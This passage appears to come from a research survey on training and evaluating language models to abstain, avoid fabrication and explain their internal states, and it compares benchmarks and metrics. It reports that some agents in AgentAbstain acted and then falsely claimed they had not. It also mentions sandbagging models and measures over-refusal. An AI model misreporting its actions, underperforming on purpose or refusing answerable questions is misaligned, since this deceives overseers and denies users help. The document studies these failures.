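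The original researchers expected this training to reduce fabrication, because removing true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but they found no such reduction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four explanation models that Anthropic had released, the source text did not support 76% to 93% of the claims.

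During training, a separate model given only the explanation became able to answer more questions about the source text, even though fewer of the explanation's claims were true to the text. In one example, the text gives the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart, and the explanation invents several other names. A false name can still help the separate model, perhaps because it indicates that the text reveals someone's full name.

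Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Both measures rose over the same training runs, so the correlations alone don't show that one caused the other. Changing the reward is a better test of causation. In their method, Flow-NLA, the second model receives the explanation and a noisy version of the hidden state, and has to remove the noise.

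The new reward can recognise information that the old one misses. Suppose a hidden state could point left, right, up or down, and the explanation rules out up and down. Left and right average to zero, so the explanation doesn't help a model that has to guess the state from text alone. If a noisy hidden state points up and to the right, however, ruling out up makes "right" the clear choice. The explanation then earns a higher reward without having to add a false detail that moves the average. These are the results for the old and new rewards:

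| Model | Unsupported claims, old reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, old reward | Questions about the text answered correctly, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The share of unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 percentage points with almost no loss of useful information, though most claims were still unsupported. The check compares claims with the source text, so some unsupported claims may correctly describe something the model represented, such as a word it expected next. Flow-NLA's reward contains no term for truth. Lek and colleagues avoided adding one based on the source text because it might teach the model to describe the text instead of the hidden state.

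### Can researchers recognise a true self-report?

A correct report doesn't prove that a model examined itself. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the sandbagging models may share incidental features with their training set, such as a response style, which the adapter could associate with sandbagging. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar problem with experiments in which researchers alter a model's hidden states and ask whether it notices. The model might detect only that something is odd. As a control, the paper proposes making the prompt odd instead, since a model that can identify changes to its hidden states should report only those changes.

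Researchers can also measure false alarms by asking the same questions when they have changed nothing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares models' reports after real and sham interventions. Only two of the eight models gave confidence ratings that distinguished real interventions from sham ones better than chance, and the better of these models ranked a real intervention above a sham one about 65% of the time.

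The parts of the network that produce a report may also help an auditor judge whether to trust it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned models on decisions that implied certain preferences, without training them to describe those preferences. With enough training, some models began to describe them accurately. In those models, the parts of the network that contributed to the decisions overlapped more with the parts that contributed to the descriptions. If the same held for introspection adapters, an auditor could discount a report that drew on different parts of the network from the behaviour it described. The paper shows this only for learned preferences in a restricted setting. The comparison also requires decisions to examine, so an auditor couldn't use it for a behaviour that has never appeared.

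## How are the methods compared, and which comparisons can be trusted?

The most trustworthy comparisons train the same model in different ways, test every version on the same questions, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Many published results lack at least one of these features. Even in a fair comparison, the best method often depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized.

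### One model, two versions

Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 test questions. Version A answers all of them and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Version B, which has had refusal training, abstains on 300 questions it can't answer correctly and 100 it can, so it gets 500 right and 100 wrong. Wen and colleagues list more than a dozen measures for results like these in their survey. The table shows the main ones, along with two from tests described below.

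| Measure | Calculation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy when answering | right ÷ answered | 60% | 83% |
| Abstention precision | justified abstentions ÷ all abstentions | undefined | 75% |
| Abstention recall | justified abstentions ÷ unknown questions | 0% | 75% |
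| Over-refusal rate | abstentions on known questions ÷ known questions | 0% | 17% |
| Penalised score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 20 | 40 |
| F-score (SimpleQA) | 2 × right ÷ (all questions + answered) | 60% | 62.5% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% |

A paper could use this table to argue for either version. The choice depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −w, version A scores 600 − 400w and version B scores 500 − 100w. B gives up 100 right answers to avoid 300 wrong ones, so it scores higher only when w is greater than 1/3.

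Measures with the same name can also have different formulas. The formula for abstention recall in Wen and colleagues' survey counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention, while other researchers count only the questions labelled unanswerable. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 answerable questions incorrectly and abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable ones. Its recall is 60 ÷ 100 = 60% if only the unanswerable questions count, but 60 ÷ (60 + 40 + 30) = 46% by the survey's formula.

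### Caution or better judgment?

Version B may simply be more cautious than version A, without being any better at recognising what it doesn't know. To find out, a researcher can rank A's answers by confidence, for example by how often A repeats an answer when sampled, and discard the least confident ones. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Answers kept | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
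|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 800 | 200 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of answers kept gives a risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better. Averaging these five points puts the area at roughly 16.4%.

With 600 answers kept, version A has 540 right and 60 wrong, while B also answered 600 questions and got 500 right and 100 wrong. Refusal training would then have done worse than simply filtering the untrained model's answers. This is realistic, since Cohen and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers was nearly as effective as their IDK token. However, the curve doesn't show where a model will stop answering when nobody filters its output, so a good comparison also reports each version's default behavior.

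### Short factual questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test that grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each question has a single indisputable answer, and the questions were selected to be difficult for GPT-4. The set has 4,326 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025). *Thomson* (2026) uses SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version that corrects faulty labels, repetition and an uneven choice of topics.

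SimpleQA's F-score combines overall accuracy with accuracy when answering, and has no fixed penalty for a wrong answer. By the formula in the table, answering one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model that scores 60% gains by guessing when it is more than 30% sure, and one that scores 20% gains when it is more than 10% sure. Weak models, which researchers in this field usually fine-tune, gain most from guessing.

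Graders also differ in how they treat incomplete answers. If a question asks for a full date and the model gives only the year, *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) counts the answer as not attempted, because it doesn't contradict the correct answer. *Cortex* (2026) instructs its grader to count incomplete answers as incorrect. For a model with 450 right answers, 250 wrong ones, 100 incomplete ones and 200 abstentions, the error rate is 25% under the first rule and 35% under the second.

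*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives incomplete answers their own grade. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models receive no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

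The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the penalised score from the table above, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. The original paper also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it didn't get fully right. The table shows four models from the paper. The share of wrong answers and some other values were calculated from the paper's figures.

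| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

GPT-5 shares first place on accuracy but has the lowest index of the four. Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Another weakness, noted by Jackson and colleagues, is that a model that always abstained would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

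### Questions without a good answer

*AbstentionBench* has 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering the six reasons for abstaining described earlier. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Three of the datasets come from mathematics and science problems with the necessary context deleted. The original problems stay in the test, so a model that always abstains loses precision.

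The benchmark's best-known finding is that reasoning fine-tuning lowered abstention by 24% on average. The researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Each reasoning model was fine-tuned from the ordinary assistant it was compared with, so differences in architecture or pretraining data can't explain the drop. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training raised accuracy. But two pairs of models from early 2025 don't show that all reasoning training has the same effect.

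Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model in *AbstentionBench*, with little loss of precision, so the models had kept some ability to abstain that they didn't use by default.

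In the Tülu recipe, supervised fine-tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The researchers suspect the training data contained too few such questions.

### Tasks in pairs

A test made only of unanswerable questions rewards a model that refuses everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing AI agents, which can use tools, on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should complete and a copy with one change that makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, an agent may have to check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing. In the altered copy, the version is 2024 in the file but 2025 in the registry.

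An agent gets credit only if it completes the sound task and abstains on the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The combined score doesn't show that Gemini passed more of the sound tasks (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus) while Opus passed more of the altered ones (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini).

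Liu and colleagues also checked the record of each agent's actions, not just its final message. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those on altered tasks, the agent carried out the action and then claimed it had not. A judge that read only the final message would usually mark this fabricated claim as a successful abstention.

### Comparisons on the same model

The ratio from the worked example, right answers lost per wrong answer avoided, can also be used to examine direct comparisons. Version B lost 100 right answers and avoided 300 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.33. Discarding A's answers at random would have lost 600 right answers for every 400 wrong ones avoided, a ratio of 1.5. A method is better than chance at selecting which answers to discard only if its ratio is below the random one.

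The next table applies this calculation to published results. Each row compares two versions of one model on the same test, with the more cautious version second. For biographies, the table counts claims instead of answers.

| Model and test | Change in training | Right answers lost per wrong one avoided | If discarded at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA (Zhu and colleagues) | Standard SFT to refusal training | 0.39 | 1.4 |
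| Same | Refusal training to CRaFT | 0.83 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, four question sets (*TruthRL*) | Standard SFT to R-Tuning | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Same | RL with two scores to RL with three | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 4B, biographies (Becker and colleagues) | Human answers to UNIT-cut | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Same | UNIT-cut to Recall Rewrite | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, mixed questions (Liang and colleagues) | RL to SFT that includes the RL questions | 2.6 | 1.1 |

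We can't use the ratios to rank methods from different rows because the tests and models differ. Judging by the ratios, though, refusal training, filtering and three-valued rewards all beat random caution. UNIT-cut has by far the lowest ratio. In the *TruthRL* experiment, RL with a three-valued reward was better than R-Tuning at any penalty, but that version of R-Tuning was a weak baseline because its training data still encouraged guessing.

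The last row comes from the most closely matched comparison of SFT and RL. Liang and colleagues tested whether SFT on the same questions could replace RL. They had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning examples for the RL questions, added these to their supervised data, and trained for as many steps as the RL run. They also tried putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them with an unanswerable question. The table gives percentages of each kind of question.

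| Version of Qwen 2.5 3B | Answerable, correct | Answerable, abstained | Unanswerable, abstained | Unanswerable, abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| SFT that includes the RL questions | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

SFT produced more abstentions and more correct explanations of what is missing, while RL produced more correct answers. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the SFT version would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 2.6 times the credit for a right one. That calculation gives no credit for explanations, so a designer who values them might still prefer SFT.

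The table of ratios leaves out DPO because the most direct comparison has no right answers to count. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO on three models that read both images and text, all trained on the same 10,000 examples. ORPO and SimPO learn from preferences, as DPO does, but need no reference model. All 900 test questions asked for something the image didn't show. The table below gives the percentage of questions each model refused when nothing in the prompt suggested refusing.

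| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

DPO worked almost as well as SFT on Qwen but barely worked on the larger InternVL model, so testing only one of them would have been misleading. The over-refusal check used an easy task, asking each model to describe 176 images, and no version refused. This rules out blanket refusal, but it doesn't show how often the models would refuse a difficult question that the image does answer.

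Researchers also use DPO after SFT instead of in place of it. Wen and colleagues cite two groups that added DPO after refusal training to reduce over-refusal. One of these groups also found that models trained with LoRA over-refused less than fully fine-tuned models, so a comparison can be unfair if one method uses LoRA and the other uses full fine-tuning.

None of these experiments compares filtering directly with DPO or RL. Becker and colleagues compared several ways to filter or rewrite answers, but they trained every version with SFT. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Suresh and colleagues included a filtered dataset.

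### Why results from different papers don't line up

**Each model has its own unknown questions.** Suppose two models abstain at random. If 40% of the test questions are unknown to one model and 70% are unknown to the other, their abstention precision will be 40% and 70%. A model can therefore look better at abstaining just because more of the questions are unknown to it. Zhu and colleagues found that the set of unknown questions also changes with the number of sampled answers and with training. Raw counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a fixed set of questions avoid this problem.

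**Baselines are often too weak.** Liang and colleagues found that RL raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 59 points over the original model, but by only 9 over the same model with five examples in its prompt. The choice of prompt also matters. Suresh and colleagues instructed models to refuse when evidence was lacking. Moving that instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points for both InternVL models and raised them by 15 for Qwen. Comparing a carefully tuned training method with a single prompt will tend to overstate the benefit of training.

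**Papers disagree about what counts as a fabrication.** *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions about a software library. A GPT-4 judge marked 18% of the answers as wrong, 44% as correct and 38% as correct with extra details. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, which can't confirm details it doesn't contain. Depending on how many answers had false extra details, between 18% and 56% of all answers could contain a fabricated claim. SimpleQA's graders, by contrast, mark an answer incorrect if it adds a false claim.

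**Automated judges make mistakes.** The judge in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it were equally likely to err in either direction, a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 7.6 points. Errors that depend on wording are worse, because fine-tuning changes how a model words its abstentions. A judge that recognises "I don't know" but misses a polite correction of a false premise will favour a model trained to say "I don't know".

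**Some replies both abstain and answer.** In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, the share of the smaller InternVL model's replies that combined a refusal with an attempt to answer rose from 2% before training to 31% after SFT and 33% after ORPO. *AbstentionBench* counts expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention, while Suresh and colleagues count a hedged answer as an attempt. "I can't be certain, but Benedict is in Louisiana" could therefore raise a model's score in one paper and lower it in another. Wen and colleagues suggest scoring the abstention and the answer separately and combining the two scores with weights.

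### Figures for released models

Developers and independent testers can publish very different figures for nearly the same finished model. According to the outlet Aigazine, which cites an OpenAI system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, and 7.3% of its replies contained a major error. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at its high setting answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, chose questions that only an expert would be likely to answer. The four figures also have different denominators, which are, in order, claims, replies, all questions, and questions the model did not answer correctly.

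Reported improvements also depend on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Aigazine describes a drop of 30–40% in hallucinations for GPT-5.2. The share of replies with a major error fell from 8.8% in GPT-5.1 to 5.8% in GPT-5.2, a drop of 34%. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, so the drop from GPT-5 is smaller, at 21%.

Newer models do far better on the measure on which GPT-5 did worst. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a leaderboard that now uses version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the model answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Changes between versions of the test may explain some of the difference from GPT-5.

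A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. On an earlier copy of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, in first place with a rate of 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many answers to expert questions, so it probably declined almost all of them.

Results for finished models rarely help a data designer, because many parts of the training change between releases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. It describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives, but objectives this broad don't identify the examples or rewards behind the improvement. Meta's account of knowledge probing for Llama 3 is more useful because it gives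 the steps, which other researchers can repeat on their own models.
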